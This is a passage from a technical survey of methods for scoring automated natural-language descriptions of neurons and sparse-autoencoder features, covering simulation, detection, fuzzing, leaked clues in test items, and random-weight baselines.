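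Random excerpts prevent this by supplying text on which the simulator should predict zero. The number of random excerpts also affects the score. With one legal sequence and nine like the one about pears, the constant prediction for the topic neuron would score 0.90 instead of 0.85, and the one for the token neuron would score 0.48 instead of 0.38. Because scores can change like this while the neurons and descriptions stay the same, it is unsafe to compare scores from studies that use different mixes of test text.

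### Broad descriptions that still score well

Bills and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's descriptions were often too broad. One of them found a neuron that responds to "don't stop", much like the feature Gao and colleagues used to show that an overly broad description can score well. EleutherAI also criticizes the score for this.

Suppose that, in the two-sequence test, the neuron fires at 10 on "stop" in a sequence that contains "don't stop", and the second sequence has no "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" then scores 1.00, the same as the correct description. If the second sequence does contain a "stop" on which the neuron is silent, the score drops to 0.65. Five random excerpts total 320 tokens, which will usually contain no "stop". The test therefore penalizes a description that names the wrong subject much more reliably than one that names the right word but omits a condition.

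*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested descriptions of neurons that GPT-4's own scores ranked in the top 0.6% of 307,200. It treated each description as a prediction of where the neuron fires, and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. About a third of the predicted firings didn't happen, and the descriptions missed half of the real ones.

### How much of the variance a topic could explain

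Chen applied the decomposition to 400 neurons from OpenAI's release. GPT-4's published simulations averaged a score of 0.160 on this sample. Chen compared them with an "oracle" that is given the true average activation of every excerpt but no information about individual tokens, so its score is exactly η. The oracle scored 0.288.

This result affects how to interpret the low averages. For a neuron with an η of 0.288, only about 8% of the variance lies between excerpts. Even a perfect account of which excerpts the neuron responds to, and how strongly, would score only 0.288 unless the simulator also predicted differences between tokens. A score of 0.2 could therefore come from a very good description of a topic or a poor description of a token. Reporting r_w and r_b separately would distinguish the two cases, which the score alone doesn't.

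The 8% doesn't establish that most neurons in GPT-2 XL respond to tokens. Variance within excerpts also includes noise and the changing activation of a neuron that responds to "held" only in legal text. The pipeline also chooses its top excerpts by their highest single activation, which favours passages with a sharp peak. Longer excerpts, chosen by average activation, might raise the share of variance between passages. A 64-token excerpt also supplies little earlier text, which may not be enough to fully activate some topic neurons.

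### Transluce's fine-tuned explainer and simulator

Choi and colleagues at Transluce used a rebuilt version of this pipeline to produce the neuron descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they released in 2024. They wanted to describe every neuron in the model, and running a large prompted simulator on many candidate descriptions for each one would have been too slow and expensive.

The researchers first changed the explainer's prompt. They thought that a number after every token made the text hard to read, so they replaced the numbers with double braces around the most active tokens. Descriptions written from this format scored higher. They also collected each neuron's most positive and most negative activations separately, which gives each neuron two descriptions. For example, one neuron has its most negative activations on text about the Pacific Northwest and its most positive ones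 on text that mentions the east or the east coast.

The largest improvement came from writing many descriptions and keeping the best. For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts produced these results:

| Description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Specific technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
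| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |

The neuron apparently responds to a string of letters in several alphabets, since its examples include the Cyrillic "НАБ". The excerpts that activate it most strongly come from legal notices, software bug reports and texts in Russian and Italian. An explainer that looks for a shared subject produces a vague description, which the simulator can't use to predict activations. The score works very well here because the correct description names exact tokens.

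To score so many candidates, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the simulator. They gave it descriptions and excerpts and trained it to output the true activation, from 0 to 10, at each token. They trained a first simulator on randomly chosen descriptions of about 2,000 neurons, used it to pick the best descriptions for another 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on those. For the explainer, they had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions of each of 2,000 neurons, then trained the explainer to produce the best-scoring one directly. Each released description is the best of 25 from the explainer. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents a neuron.

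They compared the results with human-written descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons, using strongly activating and random excerpts that had not been used to choose the descriptions. The human descriptions came from the best of four expert annotators, who could check a description's score and revise it.

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 |
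| Prompted Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The automated descriptions scored higher than the human's with both simulators, so their advantage isn't just the result of training the simulator on similar descriptions. But the comparison is uneven, because the human tried about three descriptions per neuron, while the machine tried 25 and kept the highest-scoring one.

The two rows use the same descriptions of the same neurons, but the scores rise by more than 0.2 when a different model simulates the neurons. Fine-tuning probably taught the smaller model patterns that a description leaves out, such as how strongly neurons tend to respond to "the" in a passage on their subject. The worked example showed how much that can matter for a topic neuron. Choi and colleagues warn that the simulator could also learn connections between descriptions and activations that make no sense to a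 human reader. A high score would then not mean that the description is useful to a person.

The scores in both rows are well above the average of 0.15 for GPT-2 XL, but the studies differ in almost everything, including the subject model and the corpus. Choi and colleagues tested on the 20 strongest excerpts and five random ones. In the worked example, that four-to-one ratio would lower the constant prediction's score from 0.85 to 0.71 for the topic neuron and from 0.38 to 0.25 for the token neuron. The different mix of excerpts therefore doesn't explain why Transluce's scores are higher, at least for simulators that predict a constant.

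The pattern across layers was also different in Llama, where average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. This weakens the earlier suggestion that late layers are simply harder to describe. The clusters may arise because these layers contain both neurons that suit the method and neurons that don't, but Choi and colleagues didn't sort the neurons by type.

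### Simulators and explainers since then

Chen tested a newer commercial model called Jev in 2026. A simulator needs probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns these instead of writing text. On OpenAI's neurons, Jev scored higher than GPT-4's published simulations but lower than the oracle. Most of its lead over GPT-4 came from the between-sequence term, because Jev was better at telling which excerpts activated a neuron but only slightly better, if at all, at finding the right tokens. The arrangement of OpenAI's test files leaks some information about which excerpts activate a neuron, so the lead may overstate how well Jev uses the descriptions.

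On ordinary web text, Chen used 49 SAE features from GPT-2 small instead of neurons. Jev scored 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 when Chen swapped them between features. An open 8-billion-parameter simulator that used OpenAI's original way of reading the probabilities scored 0.194 with the correct descriptions and 0.019 with the swapped ones. Both models clearly used the descriptions, and here Jev's score came mostly from within the excerpts. These scores don't measure progress since GPT-4, because there are no GPT-4 scores from the same test.

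*NeuronScope* divides a neuron's top-activating examples into several groups, each with its own trigger, and writes a separate description for each group. For a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text, a simulator could use two precise descriptions instead of one vague one.

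## Scoring a description with yes-or-no questions

A simulator has to predict a number for every token, which takes a capable model and a lot of text. Since 2024, many researchers have instead asked the scorer an easier yes-or-no question, whether an excerpt fits the description. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) present four tests based on this idea: detection, fuzzing, surprisal scoring and embedding scoring. They designed the tests for SAE features, but the tests also work for neurons.

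Cost was one reason for the change. Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would take to score 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each:

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole excerpt in one run | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

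The $31,500 is hypothetical because one-run simulation requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to tokens in its own prompt, and the companies that sell closed models don't provide them. At the Llama prices, detection for all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would cost about $2,700, and token-by-token simulation would cost about $86,000.

The other reason is that an SAE feature is off in nearly all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should mainly separate text where the feature is active from text where it isn't. Predicting the exact strength of the activation matters less, because a predictor that identified only when the feature was on could account for most of its variance. This argument is weaker for neurons, which are active to some degree in almost all text.

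### What the scorer sees

All four tests use short excerpts, usually 32 tokens long. In the main experiments, each feature had 100 excerpts that activated it (ten from each tenth of its activation range) and 100 that didn't.

In detection, the scorer reads the description and five excerpts in random order. It returns a 1 for each excerpt that fits the description and a 0 for each that doesn't, without having to identify which token activates the feature. The prompt's worked examples aren't entirely consistent. For a description about American football positions, "specifically the tight end", the sample answer gives a 1 to an excerpt about a tackle and a guard but a 0 to one about a defensive end.

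Fuzzing uses the same format, but double angle brackets mark certain tokens in each excerpt. The scorer decides whether every marked token fits the description. In the correct items, the marks are on the tokens where the feature was active. EleutherAI made the incorrect items in its 2024 trial by marking the wrong tokens in excerpts that did activate the feature. The later version, the *eleuther_fuzz* scoring method on Neuronpedia (a website that publishes feature descriptions), marks random tokens in excerpts that don't activate the feature.

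Surprisal scoring asks no question at all. A language model without chat training reads the description and then the excerpt, and the test records how probable the model finds the excerpt. It repeats this with the placeholder description "Various unrelated sentences" and takes the difference:

information value = log P(excerpt | description) − log P(excerpt | placeholder)

If the two log probabilities are −80 and −92, the information value is 12, so the description made the excerpt easier to predict. A good description should help more with activating excerpts than with others.

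Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query. A small model with 400 million parameters turns the query and each excerpt into vectors. The test then measures the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is highest when they point in the same direction. It costs about $50 for 100,000 features, making it the cheapest of the four tests.

### From answers to a number

Detection and fuzzing produce yes-or-no answers, which the researchers summarize as balanced accuracy:

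balanced accuracy = (share of correct items accepted + share of incorrect items rejected) / 2

In detection, the scorer should accept the activating excerpts and reject the others. EleutherAI's 2024 trial used 50 activating and 20 non-activating excerpts per feature. If the scorer accepts 45 of the 50 and wrongly accepts 8 of the 20, it is right on 0.90 of the activating excerpts and 0.60 of the non-activating ones. The balanced accuracy is the average of these shares, 0.75, while ordinary accuracy is 57/70, or 0.81. A scorer that said yes to everything would get an ordinary accuracy of 0.71 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing.

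Surprisal and embedding scoring give each excerpt a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. The description's score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating excerpt gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-activating one. If two activating excerpts have information values of 12 and 3, and two non-activating excerpts have 5 and −1, the activating excerpt has the higher value in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would again give 0.50.

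### How far the tests agree

Paulo and colleagues used every method to score 800 descriptions of features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. People also rated how well each description in a set of 81 fitted the text. The table gives rank correlations, which measure how similarly two methods order the descriptions.

| Test | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
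| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |

Embedding and surprisal scores correlate at 0.79 with each other but only weakly with simulation. Detection falls in between, correlating at 0.73 with fuzzing and 0.71 with embedding. This suggests, and Paulo and colleagues agree, that fuzzing and simulation mostly measure whether a description picks the right tokens, while detection, embedding and surprisal mostly measure whether it picks the right texts. The human ratings don't show which kind of test is better, because the top mark was for a description that "describes the activation of the tokens", which favours the token tests.

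The same description can score very differently depending on the method. One feature is mostly active on "is" in sentences such as "this is needed because". Its description, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognized "is" when it was marked, but couldn't tell which whole excerpts contained the right kind of verb. Another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because a simulator also has to predict which parts of the address activate the feature.

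Embedding scores have a different weakness. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tried a version that compares excerpts with each other instead of with a description. They concluded that embeddings respond too little to the token that activates the feature and too much to the surrounding text.

The same study offers a way to tell whether a low score comes from the description or the feature. The scorer sees five excerpts with marked tokens, but no description, and has to pick the one excerpt that doesn't activate the feature. People averaged 65% on 56 features from a small model, compared with 20% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as they did. A feature that scores well on this test but badly on detection probably has a clear pattern and a poor description.

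### Low scores for neurons

Neurons did much worse than SAE features on both yes-or-no tests. These are the median scores that Paulo and colleagues report:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 SAE features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 262,000 SAE features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
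| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

By this measure, descriptions of Llama's neurons are no better than descriptions of random directions. This seems to conflict with the simulation score of 0.61 that Choi and colleagues reported for the chat version of the same model. However, they kept only the best description of each neuron and tested it mainly on excerpts that activate the neuron strongly, while Paulo and colleagues tested across the whole activation range.

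The way Paulo and colleagues defined an active neuron may also have lowered their scores. They counted a neuron as active at a token only if it was among the 32 most active there. (With 256 instead of 32, the scores were slightly lower.) Suppose a topic neuron has an activation of 4 throughout a court report. If 32 other neurons exceed 4 at "tenant" but only 20 do at "the", the neuron counts as active on "the" and inactive on "tenant". No description of the neuron alone could predict that. They didn't measure how often this happens, so the size of the effect is unknown.

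The choice of examples for the explainer had a smaller effect. Drawing them from across a feature's activation range, instead of only from the top, raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77 and detection from 0.72 to 0.74. Descriptions from top examples were better at rejecting inactive text but missed more of the weaker activations. One of them described a feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. The wider sample also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the resulting broader description raised detection from 0.74 to 0.93.

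A wider sample can also hide the pattern. For a feature that responds to food, often leftovers, the description based on the top examples scored 0.89 on detection. A vague description about prepositions and articles, based on the wider sample, scored 0.54.

### The same description for two neurons

Paulo and colleagues didn't report separate scores for token and topic features, so the comparison here is inferred from how the tests work. Suppose one neuron fires on "held" only in legal text, and another fires on every token of legal text. The explainer describes both as "legal text", which is wrong for the first neuron and right for the second.

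Detection with random non-activating excerpts gives both descriptions a perfect score. Every excerpt that activates the "held" neuron is legal text and nearly all random excerpts are not, so the scorer can tell them apart without checking for the word "held".

Fuzzing can expose the error if the incorrect items use legal text. One item might mark "held" in "the court held that the tenant was liable", and another might mark "court" and "tenant" instead. A scorer given only the description "legal text" can't tell which is correct, so it accepts or rejects both and scores 0.50. In Neuronpedia's version, the incorrect item would mark a random word in an unrelated text, such as a recipe. The scorer can reject that item by its subject alone, so the wrong description passes again.

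The question is ambiguous for the topic neuron. The correct marking covers the whole excerpt, including "the" and "that", so the scorer has to decide whether even those words fit "legal text". Two reasonable scorers could disagree. If the scorer answers no, a correct description loses credit. The same excerpt also can't supply an incorrect item, because the neuron is active on all of its tokens. If the incorrect items come from excerpts on other subjects, fuzzing becomes the same test as detection, with marks that only distract the scorer.

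Short excerpts add to the problem. Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token excerpts to work badly for features that are active over longer stretches, and left those features for later work.

Showing more than one level of activity would help separate the two kinds. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) marks the token with the highest activation and, separately, every stretch that reaches at least 60% of that activation. This would mark one word for the "held" neuron and a long stretch for the topic neuron.

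### Scores by type of unit

Nobody seems to have published detection and fuzzing scores separately for token neurons and topic neurons. The nearest attempts use SAE features. EleutherAI looked for features whose activations came mostly from twenty or fewer different tokens, then put each of those tokens among 19 random ones. If the feature still fired, its activation didn't depend on context. A substantial share of features in the early layers of GPT-2 passed this test, but EleutherAI only counted them and didn't compare their scores with those of other features.

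*ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o classify each feature's trigger type before rating the feature, which provides the information needed for such a comparison. But it reports the interpretability score only as an average over 100 features.

Wang and colleagues applied the same test to ordinary SAE features and to features trained on longer spans of text. A scorer judges four active and four inactive texts of 128 tokens, four times the length of EleutherAI's excerpts. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of active texts accepted and the share of inactive texts rejected. This penalizes broad descriptions more than balanced accuracy does. Shares of 1.00 and 0.25 give a score of 0.40, whereas balanced accuracy would be 0.63, and a description that fits every text scores zero. But because the scorer still judges whole texts, the test can't show whether a description names the right token.

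A researcher could in principle use the gap between fuzzing and detection scores to guess a neuron's type, but for any single neuron the gap may be mostly noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored the same SAE features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and measured the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share near 1 means the change hardly mattered.

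Rewording only the descriptions gave values of 0.82 and 0.93 for detection in the two models tested, but 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. Every test did badly with a new random set of activating excerpts: detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07, and simulation to slightly below zero. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so the tests may still be useful for comparing large groups of features. But except under fuzzing, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another little more than they would by chance. Chen also found that some items contain cues that reveal the answer without the description.

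### Near-miss excerpts

The "held" example shows how much the detection score depends on the non-activating excerpts. The next table gives the score for three choices of non-activating text, assuming that the scorer applies each description perfectly.

| Neuron and description | Random text | Legal text without "held" | "Held" in other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Held" neuron: "legal text" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
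| "Held" neuron: "the word 'held'" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Held" neuron: "'held' in legal text" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Topic neuron: "legal text" | 1.00 | No such excerpts | 1.00 |

Random text can't separate the three descriptions of the "held" neuron, because it rarely contains legal prose or that word. Each near miss exposes one error but not the other, so a thorough test needs both kinds of near miss.

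Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random excerpts can't show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a certain context. In its 2024 trial, EleutherAI had already tried a harder test, taking the non-activating excerpts from the strongest examples of the ten most similar features. Detection scores fell from above 80% to about chance. The drop overstates the problem, because similar features are often active on the same text and EleutherAI didn't remove the overlap, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

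Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removed that overlap. Their harder excerpts activate a similar feature but not the one under test. One language model wrote the descriptions and another judged the excerpts. The score was the AUROC of how strongly the judge favoured "yes". For random samples of features in eight models, scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 with random text and from 0.64 to 0.71 with the harder excerpts. The largest drop was in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.83 to 0.68. When the two language models swapped roles, scores with the harder excerpts were again between 0.64 and 0.71.

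On average, the harder text removed 30% to 40% of the judge's advantage over guessing. So the descriptions carry some information about what distinguishes a feature from its neighbours, but much of a typical detection score comes from rejecting text that is nothing like the target. The result supports the argument about "held" but doesn't test it directly, because these were SAE features, and a similar feature isn't necessarily one with the same subject and a different trigger word.

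Near misses matter most for units that fire rarely. Suppose a neuron is active in one of 1,000 excerpts, and its description fits that excerpt and one other. Half of the description's positive predictions are wrong, and its F1 score is 0.67. But its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, because it fits the active excerpt and only one of the 999 inactive ones.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 measures for this weakness. They took concept labels that matched a neuron and doubled the number of positive labels by adding wrong ones at random. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54% of the neurons, and AUROC for 59%. F1 and ordinary correlation fell for nearly all of them, but correlation on a mix of top and random excerpts, which is usual for simulation, fell for only 60%. Balanced accuracy can therefore hide an incomplete description of a rare neuron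 that fires only when both a word and a subject are present.

Another way to catch a broad description is to have a language model write new text that fits it, then check whether the unit activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases. The published description of one SAE feature was about web development instructions, but text written to fit it produced no activation because the feature responds to the programming language Dart. Another description named third-person singular verbs, but the actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

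*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features that never fired on text written to activate them, even though their automated scores were above 0.9. Three of them may have failed to fire because the new passages had no text before the trigger.

Tests that use generated text have the opposite blind spot. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that they favour descriptions that are too narrow. If a feature fires on "stop" after both "don't" and "won't", text generated from a description that mentions only "don't" will activate it every time. Detection on a wide sample of real excerpts would catch this error, since the scorer would reject excerpts with "won't" even though the feature fires on them.

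Researchers can now collect near misses automatically. According to its documentation, Delphi, the code library that Paulo and colleagues released, can search for non-activating excerpts similar in meaning to the activating ones. For the "held" neuron, this would probably find legal text without the word, which is the near miss that shows that a topic description is wrong. It would be less likely to find "held" in a love letter. For a topic neuron, the closest non-activating excerpts would come from neighbouring subjects, such as an estate agent's advice to tenants, and would test where the topic ends.

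## High scores that say little about the description or the model

Detection is easy when the non-activating text is random. Some test items are even easier, because a simple program can answer them without reading the text or the description. Chen audited four public pipelines and found that test items in three of them contained clues to the answer.

Even when a score does depend on the description, it can be weak evidence of what the language model has learned, because networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, also contain units that are easy to describe.

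### Clues in the fuzzing items

Neuronpedia keeps records of past fuzzing runs. Chen took 500 random SAE features from one layer of GPT-2 small. These features had 1,001 runs by language-model scorers. A run typically has 20 excerpts that activate the feature and five that don't. The pipeline cuts an activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak normally falls on the ninth token, the centre, as it did in 91.3% of activating excerpts.

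In an activating excerpt, the marked tokens that the scorer has to judge almost always include the peak, which is at the centre. In a non-activating excerpt, the pipeline places the marks with a random number generator, but it restarts the generator from the same seed each time, so the marks land in the same positions in every such excerpt and almost never on the centre token.

A rule that outputs yes whenever the centre token has a mark reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, which had the description and the text, averaged 0.838.

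The number of marks is a second clue. In activating excerpts, the pipeline marks only tokens that reach 30% of the peak, but it sets the number of marks in a non-activating excerpt by counting every active token, however weak. Non-activating excerpts therefore average 3.6 marks and activating ones 1.9. A rule that used only this count scored 0.969.

Chen derives a limit on how well any rule of this kind can do:

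highest balanced accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how differently the pipeline marks the two kinds of excerpt, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose every non-activating excerpt has four marks but only 6% of activating ones do. TV is then 0.94, and the best rule based on the number of marks scores 0.97. If the pipeline gave each non-activating excerpt the marks of a randomly chosen activating one, TV would be 0 and no such rule could beat guessing. Chen proposes this fix but hasn't tested it.

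The clues differ between pipelines:

| Fuzzing items | Rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | Centre token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, default settings | 25th token has no mark | 0.978 | – |

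The Gemma runs, which cover only 12 features, use longer excerpts in which the peak can fall anywhere. This removes the position clue but leaves the count. Delphi no longer centres its excerpts by default, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating excerpt. Chen also found that the explainer had already seen ten of Delphi's 50 activating test excerpts for each feature. Detection shows the excerpts without marks, so none of these rules work there.

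### Clues in the simulation data

OpenAI's files for the neurons of GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts first and the random ones afterwards, so an excerpt's position is another clue to its activations. Chen tried predicting 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for the rest. Averaged over 400 neurons, this rule's simulation score was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4.

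GPT-4 wasn't given the order, so it can't have used this clue. But like the oracle described earlier, the rule beats GPT-4 without any information about which tokens matter.

Centred excerpts are also a problem for simulation, and more so for units that respond to single tokens. Predicting 1 on the centre token and 0 elsewhere scored 0.732 on Neuronpedia's GPT-2 features. According to Chen's formula, the score of this prediction is

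r = (m_c − m_o) × √(p(1 − p)) / s

Here m_c is the average activation on centre tokens, m_o the average on all other tokens, p the share of tokens that are at the centre and s the standard deviation of the activations. In a sample of 20 activating and five non-activating excerpts, each 17 tokens long, the prediction scores 0.89 for a token neuron that has an activation of 10 on the centre token of each activating excerpt and 0 everywhere else. It scores 0 for a topic neuron that has an activation of 4 on every token of the activating excerpts, because the two averages are equal. A comparison of token and topic neurons on centred excerpts would therefore favour the token neurons, regardless of their descriptions.

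### Whether the clues affected published scores

Neuronpedia doesn't record which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks in non-activating excerpts fell at random, the centre rule's score would drop to 0.880, because 3.6 marks on 17 tokens would cover the centre about a fifth of the time. The rule would then beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no clear advantage. The count rule doesn't depend on this assumption.

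The language models showed little sign of using the position clue. For 50 of the features, Chen looked at the few items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Three scorers each judged 11 activating excerpts with no mark on the centre token and correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. All three rejected the five non-activating excerpts that had a mark there. These numbers are too small to settle the question. The scorers also did somewhat better on features where the count rule did better, so they may have partly relied on the number of marks.

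Chen also tested whether the clues change which features score highest. The commercial model Jev simulated 49 features on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on ordinary web text. Its average score fell from 0.478 on the excerpts to 0.331 on the web text, but the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.73. The web excerpts were longer and included a larger share of non-activating text, so the clues may not account for the whole drop. The test used one scorer and one SAE, and doesn't rule out some reordering of the features.

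The clues matter more when researchers train a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's excerpts to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, 83% of the first score, so the first model had mostly learned where activations tend to fall. On ordinary web text, the version with descriptions scored only 0.193. Choi and colleagues also trained their simulator on excerpts and activations. Training it again without descriptions would show how much of its 0.61 score depends on them.

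### Controls on ordinary text

To remove the position clue, Chen cut 64-token excerpts from web text so that the peak fell at a random position, and added randomly chosen excerpts. The best single position for all features then scored only 0.015, even though it was picked after seeing the results.

These are the excerpts from the test described earlier, in which the scores of Jev and the open 8-billion-parameter simulator fell almost to zero when Chen swapped descriptions between features. Swapping is a good control because it keeps the excerpts, the activations and the style of the descriptions the same.

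The smaller simulator's result was still weak. Chen compared it with a rule that uses the true activations to pick the best position for each feature. That rule scored 0.171, and the simulator beat it on only 25 of the 49 features. The comparison favors the rule, because with about ten excerpts per feature, some position will fit well by luck. Jev beat the same rule on 38 features.

### Tests without descriptions

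Paulo and Belrose took another approach, a test that leaves out the description and consists of picking one intruder from five excerpts. The intruder comes from text that activates other features, and some of its tokens, chosen at random, are also marked. The number of marked tokens is the average for the activating excerpts, rounded down, which removes most of the clue that the count would give. The position of the marks could still be a clue if the pipeline cuts the activating excerpts around their peaks, because the marks in those four excerpts would then line up.

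Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on a feature correlated with people's accuracy at 0.84, close to the 0.87 at which two people agreed with each other. But the test needs a capable scorer. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, little better than guessing. Claude's results correlated more strongly with fuzzing (0.74) than with detection (0.59), probably because both the intruder test and fuzzing show which tokens are active.

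Paulo and Belrose argue that a unit can be interpretable even if nobody can put its meaning into a short phrase. Their test doesn't require such a phrase, which is an advantage for units like the GPT-2 XL neuron that fires when a pattern breaks, which GPT-4 described badly. But the test measures only whether the excerpts have something recognizable in common. If four excerpts have a mark on "small" and the fifth has one on some other word, the fifth is obviously the odd one out, whether or not the network has learned anything.

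### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether scores depend on training. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of the same models:

| Version | Token vectors | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
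| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Fully re-randomized | Random | Random |
| Re-randomized except token vectors | Trained | Random |
| Control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

The re-randomized weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features and then judged the fuzzing items.

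In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored worse relative to the trained one. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Heap and colleagues trained their SAEs, which could therefore find whatever regularities the random network had. Paulo and colleagues tested an SAE whose own directions were random, so its score of only 0.55 on fuzzing need not conflict with this result.

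Those regularities were mostly single tokens. One feature in layer 20 of a fully re-randomized model fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and a lighting company's name, which have only the token in common. The explainer wrongly described this feature as firing on nouns for people or things with authority over something. Another feature, in layer 12, fires on "small". The explainer described it as firing on adjectives of size, which is nearly right.

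### Why token identity survives

A random network applies the same weights at every position, so if "trainers" always starts as the same vector, a random MLP always turns it into the same new vector, apart from what attention has added from earlier words. Other tokens start as different vectors, and random weights are unlikely to make two of them coincide in a space with thousands of dimensions. The current token therefore stays easy to identify many layers later.

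Heap and colleagues give a simple version of the argument. Suppose that a vector x is a sum of a few directions out of many:

x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the directions, and z is a list, mostly zeros, of how strongly each one is present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an SAE can still recover it. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random MLPs also preserved this structure and sometimes made their inputs look even sparser. They leave open which of these effects matters more in a transformer.

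The control supports this explanation. It kept the trained weights but used a different vector for the word "trainers" each time it appeared. The scores fell almost to chance because the word's occurrences no longer had anything in common.

Heap and colleagues didn't test neurons, but a similar argument probably applies to them. A neuron with a random input vector will match one token's vector more closely than any other. If that token is common, the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly may all contain it, and a description that names the token would do well on a test made mostly of strongly activating excerpts. A high score for a token neuron is therefore weak evidence that training produced its response to the token. Most of OPT's token detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them, which is better evidence because only about half would do so with random weights.

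### A measure that did separate them

Heap and colleagues expected trained models to have more complex features, so they measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. They added up the feature's activation on each token across its top-activating examples and divided by the total, which gives each token a share p. The token-distribution entropy is then

H = −Σ p × log p

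A feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, using natural logarithms. A feature whose activation is split evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 1.39, and one split evenly over twenty has an entropy of 3.00.

In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the random versions it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. The control had high entropy throughout.

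High entropy alone doesn't make a feature meaningful, since the control's features also had high entropy and their descriptions were no better than guesses. The informative cases are features with both high entropy and a high score. In the random versions of the largest model, descriptions tended to be worse for features with higher entropy. The trained version, however, had some features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, as a well-described topic neuron would.

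Like the coverage count, entropy doesn't distinguish a neuron that fires on "held" only in legal text from one that fires on every "held". Both have an entropy of 0. A random network could easily contain a neuron that fires on every "held", but is unlikely to contain one that does so only in legal text.

### Dead salmon and null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats results like these as a general problem. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to human emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

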